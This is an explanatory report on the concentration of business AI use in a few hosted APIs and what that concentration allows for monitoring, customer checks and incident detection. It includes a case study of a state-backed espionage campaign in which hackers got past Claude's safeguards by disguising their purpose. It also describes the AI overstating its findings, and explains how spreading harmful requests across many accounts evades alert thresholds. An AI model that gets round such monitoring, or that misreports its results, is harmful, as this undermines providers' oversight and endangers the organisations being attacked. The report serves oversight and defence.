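# Concentration of business AI use in a few hosted APIs, and what it allows for monitoring and oversight

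## How companies reach AI models, and who can see what they do

Businesses that use large AI models seldom run the models themselves. Most of their spending on models goes to a handful of companies that keep a model on their own servers, or on a partner's, and sell access to it over the internet. Customers' requests pass through machines the seller controls, so the seller can record them, look for signs of misuse, ask customers who they are and cut off their access. This matters for safety because the seller may be the only outsider able to notice that someone is using a model to break into computers or run a fraud. When a business runs a model on its own machines, no seller handles its requests.

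### Weights, tokens and APIs

A trained model consists of a very long list of numbers, called *weights*, that determine its output for a given input. Anyone with the weights and suitable computers can run the model. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review that drew on more than 100 experts (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026). Copying the finished weights, however, is no harder than copying any other large file.

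The company that trained a model is its *developer*. If the developer keeps the weights private, so that customers can only rent access, the model is *closed-weight*. Anthropic's Claude models and most of OpenAI's are examples. An *open-weight* model, such as DeepSeek's R1 or Meta's Llama, has weights that anyone can download and run. People often call these models "open source", usually wrongly, since most developers who publish weights withhold the training code and data.

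Customers' software uses a rented model through an *API* (application programming interface), which sends requests to the model on someone else's servers and returns its answers. Providers measure and price this traffic in *tokens*, units of text about three quarters of an English word long. Token prices vary by model, so a company's *token share* (its share of all tokens processed) can differ a good deal from its *spend share* (its share of all money paid).

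### One request, five routes

A bank might use an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks with little human supervision, to review its software. The agent sends a model the source code of a payment system with a request to find security flaws. The bank has good reason to care who can read this exchange, because the code is confidential and the answer may describe flaws that someone could use to steal from the bank.

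The simplest route is the developer's own API. By default, OpenAI keeps prompts and responses in abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* gives the same limit for its API, and a longer one for content flagged by automated classifiers. Software does most of the reading. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, no employee can open a stored conversation with its most capable models by default, but a small group of approved reviewers can open what the safety systems flag, and a tamper-proof log records each access. The developer also holds the customer's account details, can close the account, and can alter the model for every customer at once by changing the copy on its servers. Some customers negotiate *zero data retention*, under which the developer does not store requests and answers after processing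 them, though automated checks can still examine each request as it passes through.

A bank whose other systems already run on Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud can buy a closed model through that cloud instead of from the model's developer, using the billing and access controls it already has. How much the developer sees then depends on the cloud. On Bedrock, the model service of Amazon Web Services (AWS), the developer sees very little. AWS's *Data retention* explains that for Claude Fable 5 and its successors, AWS keeps the prompts and answers and may review them, because Anthropic makes human review a condition of access, but Anthropic does not receive the text. For an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, AWS keeps nothing. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS also checks for violations itself. If it finds a possible one, it emails the account holder and may suspend access to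 one model or to the whole service.

Microsoft's equivalent, Foundry, divides the work differently. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available* states that Anthropic operates the model and processes the data, while Microsoft supplies the sign-in, access control and usage tracking. Flagged content can therefore reach Anthropic's reviewers even when the model runs in Microsoft's data centres. InfoQ (2026) quoted a Reddit comment from a practitioner whose client, a big Dutch bank, forbids using Claude through Foundry because of how data is handled there. The concern is understandable, but one anonymous comment is weak evidence of how banks choose. On either cloud, the bank never holds the weights, so the developer controls changes to the model. Anthropic's usage policy and live classifiers also apply to its most capable models on every platform, according to Anthropic's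 *Covered Models*.

With an open-weight model, the bank need not deal with the developer. It can use an *inference provider*, a company that runs models, often ones that others trained, and sells access by API. One such company, Fireworks, does not log prompts or answers for open models unless the customer opts in. According to Fireworks' *Zero Data Retention*, the text exists only in volatile memory while the request runs, or for some minutes longer if the customer uses caching. One of its interfaces, however, stores conversations for 30 days unless the customer declines. Otherwise, Fireworks routinely records only metadata, such as the number of tokens. It has the bank as an account holder and can refuse to serve it, but has no record of what the bank asked. Keeping no record is a policy choice, since the text passes through the provider's machines and a law or a contract could require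 the provider to keep it. The developer sees neither the request nor the customer. It can publish a corrected version of the model but, as Bengio and colleagues point out, cannot guarantee that anyone will adopt it.

Any route that uses an API can also include a *gateway*, a service that forwards requests to many models and providers, and this can add another company that handles the request. OpenRouter, a large gateway, stores metadata on each request. It keeps the text only if the customer opts in, with exceptions for child-abuse material and for certain models whose terms require retention for safety.

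The bank can also *self-host*, which means downloading the weights and running them without a model provider, on machines it owns or rents. Renting a machine is quite different from renting a model, even when the same open-weight model runs in the same data centre. AWS's *Isolate data from your own operators* states that no AWS system or employee has any way to read the memory of a customer's rented machine or the data stored with it. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a proposal for using cloud companies as intermediaries in AI regulation, says these companies can still see billing information and basic technical data on how the customer uses the hardware. From these a cloud company could probably tell that a customer was training a very large model, but it could not tell which data went into the training without access to the customer's code and data. It also could not see the bank's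 payment code or the flaws in it.

The cloud company can still switch off the machines, but the bank can take its copy of the weights elsewhere. The bank's internal controls also weaken. AWS warns that its tools for restricting which DeepSeek models a company's staff may use do not work on models running directly on rented machines.

When a bank runs an open-weight model on its own hardware, no outside company can see how the model is used. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) states that nobody can centrally monitor or moderate such models. The developer cannot recall them either. Sites such as Hugging Face can take down a download page, which hinders casual users but does not affect copies already made. Developers have to rely on indirect signals, and *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists several: abuse that shows up on comparable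 closed models, modified versions that people post in public, shared warning systems, and watermarks or fingerprints built into the model. It acknowledges that these do not fully make up for the lack of direct monitoring.

A bank that hosts its own model can still be monitored, because it can log everything its agent does and its regulator can ask for the logs. But a criminal who downloads the same weights won't keep logs for anyone to inspect.

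The table gives the position under the standard terms described above. "Customer" means the bank.

| Route | Who can read the request | Who knows the customer | Who can cut off access | Who can change the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Developer's own API | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| 2a. Cloud resale, cloud company handles the data (Claude on Amazon Bedrock) | Cloud company, for models whose terms require it | Cloud company | Cloud company; developer sets conditions of access | Developer |
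| 2b. Cloud resale, developer operates the model (Claude on Microsoft Foundry) | Developer | Cloud company, through sign-in and billing | Cloud company or developer | Developer |
| 3. Inference provider running an open-weight model | Inference provider, which may store nothing | Inference provider | Inference provider | Inference provider |
| 4. Open weights on rented cloud machines | Customer only | Cloud company, through billing and hardware use | Cloud company, for the machines only | Customer |
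| 5. Open weights on the customer's own machines | Customer only | No outsider | No outsider | Customer |

### Three kinds of oversight

*Usage monitoring* means examining requests and answers for signs of misuse. Examining them one at a time catches only some misuse. Someone trying to get past a model's safeguards may send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request in the hope that one works. Anthropic lists this, along with espionage and extortion campaigns, as a pattern visible only across many requests. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) makes a similar point about longer and more complex tasks. Monitoring across requests requires access to the text for some time after each request.

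*Incident detection* means noticing that an AI system has failed, or that someone has misused it, in a way that did or could cause harm. It comes before incident reporting, in which a company documents the incident and shares it with others. The evidence may be in the provider's logs, or the victim may discover a break-in, which someone then has to trace to a model and an account.

*Know-your-customer* (KYC) checks come from banking, where rules against money laundering require institutions to identify customers, verify their identities and watch for suspicious dealings. In AI, these checks help sellers distinguish between requests that monitoring alone cannot tell apart. For example, a request to find flaws in payment code looks much the same whether it comes from the bank that owns the code or from a thief with a stolen copy, so the seller has to know who is asking.

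The three require different things, so they fail on different routes. A cloud company that rents out bare machines can check its customers' identities but cannot monitor what the model does. Amazon can access both a Bedrock customer's identity and its text, while the model's developer, which knows the model best, can access neither.

### The argument from few providers

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022), a chapter on how developers should release their models, made an early case for oversight through hosted access. It objected to treating release as a question of which information to publish, because a developer can let people use a model without giving them weights they could copy. Shevlane called this approach *structured access* and described two types of control. Use controls govern who may use a model and for what. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from getting around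 the use controls by retraining the model or building their own version. For example, a cap on the number of queries makes it harder to build a version through *distillation*, which means training one model on the outputs of another.

Shevlane's main example was GPT-3, which OpenAI offered through an API. OpenAI treated some uses as generally safe (extracting keywords), banned others (spam) and judged a third group case by case (social media posts). It could enforce these rules by monitoring requests and blocking offenders, and it could change the rules later. Shevlane contrasted this with DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot. Its developers worried about offensive output, so they published the model without the code that produces text. Users could not generate text with the release alone, but those who found substitute code online had full use of the model. Shevlane concluded that partial disclosure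 cannot limit people to harmless uses, and that a developer cannot take back what it has disclosed.

The chapter also addresses the objection that this gives power to developers with a commercial interest in the outcome. Shevlane answers that governments or independent bodies could set the rules of access. He adds that a free download gives each user freedom to use a model but no say over how others use it. His point about downloads seems right but limited. His first answer depends on outside rules that, by his own account, still had to be created.

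Structured access would work for a single developer with a single model. If most business use runs through a few companies, there are also few places to monitor, and a government can reach most of that use by regulating those companies. *Governing Through the Cloud* makes a similar argument about companies that sell computing power, comparing them to airlines, which verify passengers' identities, and to banks, which keep records and block illicit payments. Its proposal does not cover sellers of ready-made models, though it says the same methods could help there. It also notes that US and British competition authorities were already examining the concentrated market the scheme would rely on, so a market structure that makes AI oversight easier may also raise competition concerns.

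The argument depends on the company in the middle being able to see the use, and on use being concentrated. The first condition holds for some rows of the table but not others, and it may stop holding for a single customer that signs a different contract. For the second, the share of ordinary business use matters less than it might seem. People who mean harm may not choose the same routes as banks do, so a small share of all use could contain a large share of the misuse. A customer that loses its account can switch to open-weight models, and Bengio and colleagues estimated at the start of 2026 that the leading closed models were less than a year ahead of these.

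## How much business use runs through a few APIs

A few companies receive most of the money that businesses spend on AI models. Their share of tokens is smaller and, at least on gateways, shrinking. During 2026, open-weight models went from a minority of gateway traffic to a large majority. The companies' share of spending is larger than their share of tokens because a token from a closed model costs several times as much, on average, as one from an open-weight model. However, nearly every available figure comes from a company with an interest in the market, and hardly any two are shares of the same total.

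### Surveys of spending

Menlo Ventures (2025), a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic and OpenRouter, has published estimates going back to 2023. For its mid-2025 update, it surveyed 150 technical decision-makers at companies building AI applications, either enterprises with at least 5,000 employees or startups with at least $5 million in venture funding. They reported what share of their AI workloads ran on each model, and Menlo weighted the answers by the scale of each company's application. Open-source models, Menlo's term for open-weight ones, had 13% of workloads, down from 19% six months earlier, and closed models had the other 87%. Anthropic had the largest share at 32%, followed by OpenAI with 25% and Google with 20%.

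Menlo notes in its report that these are shares of usage. Readers could easily take them for shares of spending from the headline of its press release in the National Law Review, *Enterprise LLM Spend Reaches $8.4B as Anthropic Overtakes OpenAI*.

In December, Tully, Redfern and colleagues (2025) estimated in *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* that businesses spent $12.5 billion on model APIs that year. They gave Anthropic 40% of the market, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%, a combined 88%. Meta's Llama, Cohere, Mistral and many smaller suppliers shared the rest. Open-weight models as a group had 11%. The survey, conducted in November 2025, covered 495 US decision-makers at companies already using AI.

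The 88% is an approximation of spending based on usage, not invoices. Respondents again reported shares of workloads, which Menlo weighted by scale and checked against published revenue where it could. The $12.5 billion leaves out money paid to inference providers such as Fireworks, so it excludes what businesses pay to use Llama through them. Counting that money would lower the leaders' share, though probably not by much, because open-weight models had only about a tenth of the market at the time.

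Economists summarise such shares with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of each company's percentage share squared. A monopoly scores 10,000 and ten equal companies score 1,000. Squaring gives extra weight to large companies, so a market with one dominant seller scores higher than one that three sellers divide evenly. For the three leaders at the end of 2025, the calculation is:

40² + 27² + 21² = 1,600 + 729 + 441 = 2,770

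The remaining 12% would add at most 144, if a single company held all of it. The true figure is therefore between 2,770 and 2,914, probably near the bottom of that range because many companies share the remainder. A market of three or four equal companies would score about the same. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market above 1,800 is highly concentrated.

The index was already high in 2023, when Menlo put OpenAI's share at 50%, Anthropic's at 12% and Google's at 7%. Those three shares yield 2,693, and the 31% that went to other companies would add to that. So the index does not clearly show that concentration rose between 2023 and 2025. The three companies' combined share rose from 69% to 88%, but the largest company's share fell. In the 2024 edition, which Willison (2024) quoted on his blog, OpenAI was down to 34% and Anthropic up to 24%. A regulator that had built its arrangements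 around OpenAI, the market leader in 2023, would have been dealing with the second-largest company by 2025.

A rival survey ranks the leaders differently. For *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*, Wang, Kahl and Xu (2026) surveyed 100 executives at companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue, all from the Global 2000, a list of the world's largest public companies. OpenAI received about 56% of these companies' AI spending. Of the companies, 78% used OpenAI in production and 44% used Anthropic. The three work at Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenAI, which they disclose at the outset.

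Each firm's survey therefore puts the company it has invested in first. This suggests possible bias, but differences in the samples could account for much of the disagreement. The a16z survey left out AI coding startups, and Menlo credits Anthropic's rise largely to coding, where it estimates Anthropic's share at 54%. Very large companies also tend to have started early with OpenAI's models and kept them. Wang and colleagues compared their results with a panel of about 1,000 companies from the data firm Yipit, which put adoption of OpenAI at around 85% and of Anthropic near 55%. Adoption figures show which providers companies use, but not how much they spend on each. The a16z sample was also not random and may over-represent companies that are far along with AI.

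For oversight, the leaders' combined share matters more than their order. A 56% share contributes 3,136 to the index by itself, so the a16z figures describe an even more concentrated market than Menlo's. Eighty-one percent of the companies were using or testing three or more model families, up from 68% less than a year earlier. This may matter more for oversight, because even a provider that monitors its own API carefully may see only part of a customer's AI use.

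### Gateway traffic in 2026

Both surveys predate the surge in open-weight use. The best evidence on the surge comes from gateways, which count the tokens they forward, so their data does not depend on respondents' memory.

OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) covers 3.13 quadrillion tokens from December 2025 to November 2026. Open-weight models' share of tokens rose from 31% in the week of 1 December 2025 to 73% in the week of 9 November 2026 and 78% two weeks later. Closed models still received nearly three quarters of spending. OpenRouter's traffic includes some non-business use. Tully and colleagues treat this traffic as a gauge of what startups and independent developers use, in contrast to large enterprises. OpenRouter also earns a fee on customer spending and benefits when customers see a reason to mix models.

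Vercel, a company that hosts web applications, runs a gateway for production software and publishes monthly figures. According to Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026), the open-weight share of tokens rose from 11% in April to 29% in June. In July, open-weight models accounted for 36% of tokens and 8.6% of spending, according to Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026). *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) reports August shares of 56% of tokens and 14% of spending from Vercel's next edition. *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026) gives the same token share and reports that the average price per token fell 23.2% that month.

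Some higher figures cover shorter periods. The 62% that Vercel's chief executive announced was for a single day, 22 August. In October, heise online's *Vercel-Index* (2026) put the share above 70%, which may be for a month or a shorter period.

Vercel's method probably understates the open-weight share. For the June and July figures, it counted only DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai, which serve their own open-weight models. It excluded Moonshot's Kimi when hosted by an American inference provider, as well as OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS. Vercel also values every request at list price, so its spending shares don't reflect discounts.

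All four developers are Chinese, and the tokens Vercel counted went to the developers' own services. These customers had moved some of their traffic from American hosted APIs to Chinese ones. The Chinese companies could log that traffic, as the American companies could, but American or European authorities would find the Chinese logs much harder to obtain.

Spending through Vercel's gateway remained more concentrated than either survey suggests. Anthropic accounted for 65% of spending in July and 30% of tokens. The four largest frontier developers together accounted for 89% of spending, down from 95% in June and below 93% for the first time in seven months.

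Figures from Databricks, which sells data and AI software to companies, may better reflect ordinary corporate use. Le Monde Informatique's *IA en entreprise* (2026) describes them as drawn from more than 10,000 organisations. The open-weight share of tokens rose from 7.3% in July to a peak near 33% in September, then levelled off and was 30.9% in early November. OpenAI was cutting prices sharply as the share levelled off, but the timing does not prove that the cuts were the cause. The share covers only models that Databricks hosts itself. It excludes traffic that customers send to outside providers through Databricks' gateway, which some of the company's other charts include. Databricks earns money from hosting both open-weight and proprietary models, and it has published articles making the business case for open-weight ones.

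Ramp, a company that handles business expenses, can see which AI suppliers its customers pay. Nolan (2026) used Ramp's data in *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* and reported that 6.1% of businesses with any AI spending paid a model-serving platform in July, up from 4.5% in January. Businesses that rent open-weight models usually do so through these platforms. Ramp's economist had not yet seen any effect on spending with OpenAI or Anthropic.

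*New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that in October 44.8% of Ramp's customers paid Anthropic, 40.6% paid OpenAI and 56.8% paid for AI of some kind. As a share of the customers that paid for AI, which is the same basis as the 6.1%, that is about 79% for Anthropic and 71% for OpenAI. These percentages count companies regardless of how much each spent, and they include subscriptions as well as API use. Ramp now offers its own model routing, so it has a commercial interest.

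### How closed models lose tokens and keep the money

The price difference follows from the two kinds of share. Let *t* be the open-weight share of tokens and *s* the open-weight share of spending. The average price of an open-weight token is then proportional to *s*/*t*, and that of a closed-model token to (1 − *s*)/(1 − *t*). Dividing the second by the first gives the number of times more that a closed-model token costs:

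ratio = *t*(1 − *s*) / *s*(1 − *t*)

OpenRouter's figures are a token share *t* of 0.73 for the week of 9 November and a spending share *s* of about 0.25, which give a ratio of 0.5475/0.0675, or roughly 8. OpenRouter does not tie the spending share to one week, so the late November token share of 78% could be used instead, which raises the ratio to about 10. The table applies the formula to both gateways.

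| Gateway and period (2026) | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending | Closed-model price as a multiple of open-weight price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vercel, June | 29% | just under 4% | about 10 |
| Vercel, July | 36% | 8.6% | 6 |
| Vercel, August | 56% | 14% | 7.8 |
| OpenRouter, week of 9 November | 73% | just over 25% | about 8 |
| OpenRouter, week of 23 November | 78% | just over 25% | about 10 |

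With an eightfold price difference, the two trends are consistent. Suppose customers buy 100 tokens, 73 from open-weight models at $1 each and 27 from closed models at $8 each. They spend $73 on open-weight models and $216 on closed ones, so closed models account for 75% of spending and 27% of tokens.

Closed models' traffic on OpenRouter grew nearly fifteenfold between December 2025 and November 2026, even though their share of the total fell by two thirds. OpenRouter processed 5.4 trillion tokens in the first week of December 2025, and closed models handled 69% of them, or about 3.7 trillion. In the last full week of November 2026 it processed 250 trillion, and closed models handled 22%, or about 55 trillion. Total paid spending on OpenRouter rose 8.4 times between early January and late November, so closed models' revenue there would have grown about sixfold even if they had taken every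 dollar in January. A company that monitors a closed model had far more traffic to examine at the end of the year than at the start.

The ratio compares what customers paid on average, so it doesn't show how much the same work would cost on open-weight and closed models. On OpenRouter, a fresh input token costs nearly eight times as much as one the provider has cached from an earlier request, and an output token costs 28 times as much as a cached one. If customers use open-weight models mostly for agents that reread the same text, part of the gap comes from the lower price of cached tokens. The ratio also depends on which models customers choose. On Vercel's gateway, it fell between June and July while use of Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM 5.2 grew. Those models cost more than eleven times as much per token as DeepSeek's. Some closed models are cheap too. On Databricks' coding tests, GPT-6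 Luna had the same success rate as Claude Opus 5.5, at an average cost of $0.05 per task compared with $1.62.

### What gateways leave out

Companies that use a gateway usually want to compare models, and often to pay less. They switch readily. Among Vercel's customers with substantial traffic in both June and July, three in four changed at least a tenth of their mix of models between the two months. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) notes that the heaviest users on Vercel's gateway, those with more than 10 million requests a month, regularly use an average of 35 models. By contrast, only 11% of respondents to Menlo's mid-2025 survey had switched vendors in the past year. A bank with a negotiated contract for one model probably behaves quite differently from a gateway customer.

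Most traffic that companies send straight to a developer never reaches a gateway. Tunguz, in *model release exhaustion*, notes that OpenRouter's rankings leave out the developers' own APIs. *State of AI* (Aubakirova and Midha, 2025) puts OpenRouter's traffic in late 2025 at just over 1 trillion tokens a day, while OpenAI's API alone had averaged 8.6 trillion a day that October.

Comparing spending leads to the same conclusion. Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* estimates that OpenRouter's annualized revenue was $140 million in July 2026, from a fee of about 5% on what customers spend. Its customers were therefore spending about $2.8 billion a year on models. Menlo estimated total business API spending at $12.5 billion in 2025, and the market has grown a good deal since.

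Gateways also miss some open-weight traffic, and counting it would make business use look less concentrated. Fireworks claims to serve more than 40 trillion tokens a day, according to Constellation Research, and Together AI, another inference provider, more than 400 trillion a month. OpenRouter handled only about 36 trillion a day even at its late-November peak. Some traffic is counted twice because gateways forward requests to inference providers, but many customers clearly rent open-weight models without using a gateway.

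So the gateway shares can't be used to estimate the open-weight share of the whole market. In a hypothetical case where gateways carried a tenth of all business tokens and 75% of those went to open-weight models, the overall open-weight share would be 21% if the share in the rest of the market were 15%, and about 35% if it were 30%. Both results depend mostly on traffic outside the gateways, for which nobody publishes figures. Tunguz, an investor who follows these rankings closely, wrote that open models still made up only a fraction of all use, even after growing quickly on OpenRouter.

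The gateway data do establish the direction of change. The open-weight share rose sharply during 2026 at OpenRouter, Vercel and Databricks, even though the three have different customers and count differently. The share at Databricks has levelled off since September, which is a reason not to assume the rise will continue.

### How much companies run themselves

None of these sources measures self-hosting, the form of use that matters most for oversight. Companies' spending on a self-hosted model goes to hardware, electricity and staff, so shares of API spending exclude it. Cloud companies also cannot easily tell which of the machines they rent out are running a self-hosted model.

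The surveys give a rough upper limit on self-hosting in 2025. Apart from the few models they train from scratch, companies can self-host only open-weight models. In Menlo's mid-2025 sample, 13% of workloads ran on open-weight models, some of them at inference providers, so the self-hosted share cannot have been much higher than 13%. Other evidence from that period also suggests a low figure. Menlo named the technical difficulty of deploying open-weight models as one reason for their weak uptake. In the a16z survey, about 80% of companies were comfortable using models hosted by the model developers, up from around 40% in March 2024.

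That ceiling has since lost most of its value because open-weight use has grown so much. Constellation Research expects companies to adopt open-weight models faster than they adopt self-hosting, since inference providers will handle the hardware. This is plausible, and OpenRouter alone counted 131 inference providers in 2026, up from 78, but Constellation offers it as a hypothesis. Examples of companies building on open-weight models do not settle the question. Nolan reports that Thomson Reuters built an in-house model on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen to review documents, which it had previously done with Claude. "In-house" means that the company adapted the model itself, and such a model can run on rented servers as easily as on the company's own.

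Publicly shared models derived from Qwen also show that people are working with the weights outside any API, but not how much they use them or whether they are businesses. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, counted more than 151,000 of these derivatives, and developers were adding roughly 200 a day in the first seven months of 2026. Many are experiments or compressed versions of the same model.

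Reasonable estimates of the self-hosted share of business tokens in late 2026 therefore vary widely. If open-weight models have a third of all business tokens and companies self-host one in twenty of those, the share is less than 2%. If open-weight models have half and companies self-host half of those, it is 25%. The published data rule out neither. The lower end seems more likely for ordinary companies because these models have become so easy to rent, but that judgement rests on convenience and cost, and it does not apply to anyone who self-hosts to avoid being watched.

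### Tokens, money or the hardest tasks

Tokens are what a monitoring system reads, but they are a poor measure of activity because an agent sends its earlier instructions, files and results back to the model at every step, so the same text is counted repeatedly. In October, the average request from an agent on OpenRouter contained 86,200 tokens, against about 3,500 for one from a person. In November, accounts that behaved like agents accounted for 79% of tokens, 54% of spending and 21% of requests. Any of these three figures could be reported as the share of use by agents.

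Spending is a better guide than token counts to where mistakes would be serious. In June, Anthropic received at least 72% of Vercel customers' spending on coding agents, back-office agents and app generation, the work in which Vercel considers errors most serious. In July, DeepSeek handled nearly a third of the coding tokens on Vercel's gateway, while Anthropic received more than four fifths of the spending on coding. Buyers seem to send routine steps to cheap models and pay more when failure would do more harm. A large part of the work in which an agent could accidentally damage a company's systems still passes through a few closed APIs.

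A small share of customers also accounts for most of the spending. Kharazian estimates from Ramp's data that 1% of businesses provide 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue, and that most of them are venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services. A developer could learn a lot about the customers behind most of its revenue by checking a small number of accounts. These checks would do little to catch a fraudster with a modest budget, who would be among the other 99%.

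Neither share measures deliberate misuse well, since a criminal may need very few tokens and spend almost nothing. The risk depends more on whether the models available outside monitored APIs are good enough for the crime, and the time it takes open models to catch up with closed ones is a better guide to that than any market share. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates this lag at about four months. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, campaigns for open-source AI, but its estimate relies on outside data, including tests by the evaluator METR that measure the length of tasks a model can complete. Closed models were the first to manage tasks that take a skilled person 8 to 12 hours, while either kind can handle shorter ones.

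On this reading, nearly all use of the newest abilities passes through closed APIs for a few months, whatever the token counts show. After that, users who want to avoid monitoring can switch to an open model. The period may be getting shorter, since in Mozilla's figures the length of task that open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. But an average across many tasks may be a poor guide to a particular dangerous one. In August, Nolan wrote that many people expected Z.ai's forthcoming GLM-5.3 to rival the best American models at hacking. By November its weights were public, and it had passed 93.1% of Databricks' coding tests, against 89.1% for Claude Opus 5.5. Those tests cover ordinary engineering work, and a model that does well on them could still be worse at hacking.

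## The espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed hackers using Claude to break into other organisations' computers. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the hackers, whom it labelled GTG-1002, worked for the Chinese state and had automated most of the operation. A state-backed group could presumably have run an open-weight model where no provider would see it. Because this group used a hosted model, the case shows what a provider can learn from its own logs and do in response.

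### The attack and Anthropic's response

The group used Claude Code, a programming agent that runs commands on the user's computer while the model runs on Anthropic's servers. The group had written software that connected Claude to common security-testing tools, most of them open source. After a person entered a target, Claude mapped its systems, looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by intelligence value. The group got past Claude's safeguards at first by disguising its purpose.

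The hackers targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins. Claude often overstated its results and sometimes reported passwords that did not work, so the hackers had to check everything it found.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, judging by the speed, volume and pattern of the requests. At its peak, the operation sent several requests per second, far faster than a person could type. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack.

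That estimate covers the attacks but not the preparation for them. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said that building the software was the hardest part and took a lot of human effort. He thought the campaign would have needed a team of about ten without AI. The group still needed skilled people, but each of them could attack many more targets.

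The investigation took ten days. Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and shared its findings with authorities and industry partners. Its report, published in November, gives no start date for the campaign, so outsiders cannot tell how long the hackers were active before Anthropic noticed.

The bans may not have ended the espionage. Anthropic found signs that the hackers had handed lasting access to some networks over to other teams. Closing an account doesn't remove a back door from a victim's network. Only the victim can do that, once it knows the back door is there.

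### What critics found missing

Investigators' reports on break-ins usually include *indicators of compromise*, such as the attackers' tools or the addresses of their computers, which other organisations can search for in their own records. Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, pointed out that Anthropic had published none, so defenders could not tell whether the same group had attacked them. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, wrote on LinkedIn that Anthropic's report contained nothing to act on and that existing tools already detected the techniques it described.

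Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with it. That answers part of the criticism, but organisations without such an agreement still had no way to check. Anthropic largely decided whom to tell and what to publish, because US state laws requiring AI developers to report serious incidents took effect later.

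Jen Easterly, a former director of the US government's cybersecurity agency, credited Anthropic for coming forward but asked how often people had to step in and which tasks AI had actually sped up. Outsiders cannot check the 80 to 90% figure, because only Anthropic has the logs. Klein gave CyberScoop some of the evidence for blaming China but withheld the rest. He said the group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese operations, its targets matched the likely interests of China's Ministry of State Security, and its members worked office hours and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday.

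Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use an American model whose owner was likely to catch them. She suggested they wanted to be seen. A simpler explanation is that Claude was better at the work than any model they could run themselves, but the published evidence is not enough to tell which explanation is right. The case also cannot show how many groups avoided monitored services altogether.

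### From a flagged request to a ban

Monitoring starts with *classifiers*, automated systems that score requests and answers for signs of misuse. Some block requests outright. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) reports that Anthropic's most capable models now have real-time blocks on activities such as developing ransomware or stealing data in bulk. Attackers and defenders both do many other kinds of security work, and Anthropic's verification programme lets defenders continue with the riskier kinds. Google also uses classifiers for its Gemini models, along with protections inside the model and bans on malicious accounts.

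Most suspicious requests are too ambiguous to block, so the provider groups them by account and looks for patterns. Anthropic eventually detected GTG-1002 because its activity was sustained.

Human investigators then work out what the user was doing and which other accounts belong to the same operation. Their leads can come from a classifier's alert or, according to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, from the company's enforcement team, intelligence partners or public sources. For GTG-1002, the investigators used Claude to get through the enormous volume of data.

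If investigators confirm the misuse, the provider bans the accounts and decides whom to warn. The targets may be identifiable from the logs, so the provider can sometimes alert an organisation to a break-in it has not noticed. Warnings to other AI companies help them recognise the group if it moves to their models. The provider also uses the case to improve its classifiers, as Anthropic did after GTG-1002.

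### Why a single alert proves little

Grouping by account is necessary because harmful requests are rare. Suppose a provider handles 100 million requests a day and one in a million is harmful, which makes 100 harmful requests. Its classifier catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless requests. These numbers are invented, but they show the problem:

true alerts = 100 × 0.9 = 90

false alerts = 99,999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 100,000

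Only about one alert in 1,100 is real. If each alert took five minutes to review, the provider would need more than 1,000 people working eight-hour days to read them all. Cutting the false-alarm rate to a tenth of its current level would still leave 10,000 false alerts.

Now suppose the requests come from a million accounts that send 100 each, and that false alarms occur at random. The provider opens a case only when an account gets a set number of alerts in a day. The table shows how many harmless accounts would reach that number, and how many attackers' accounts would, depending on how the attackers spread their 100 harmful requests across accounts.

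| Alerts needed to open a case | Harmless accounts | Attackers using 5 accounts, 20 harmful requests each | Attackers using 100 accounts, 1 harmful request each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 95,000 | 5 | about 91 |
| 2 | about 4,600 | 5 | 8 or 9 |
| 3 | about 150 | 5 | fewer than 1 |
| 5 | 1 every two weeks | 5 | practically none |

With a threshold of five alerts, the provider finds all five busy attackers and almost never flags anyone else. It finds almost none of the attackers who use 100 accounts. To catch them, it has to link their accounts, for example through shared payment details or near-identical prompts. Identity checks also make it harder to open that many accounts.

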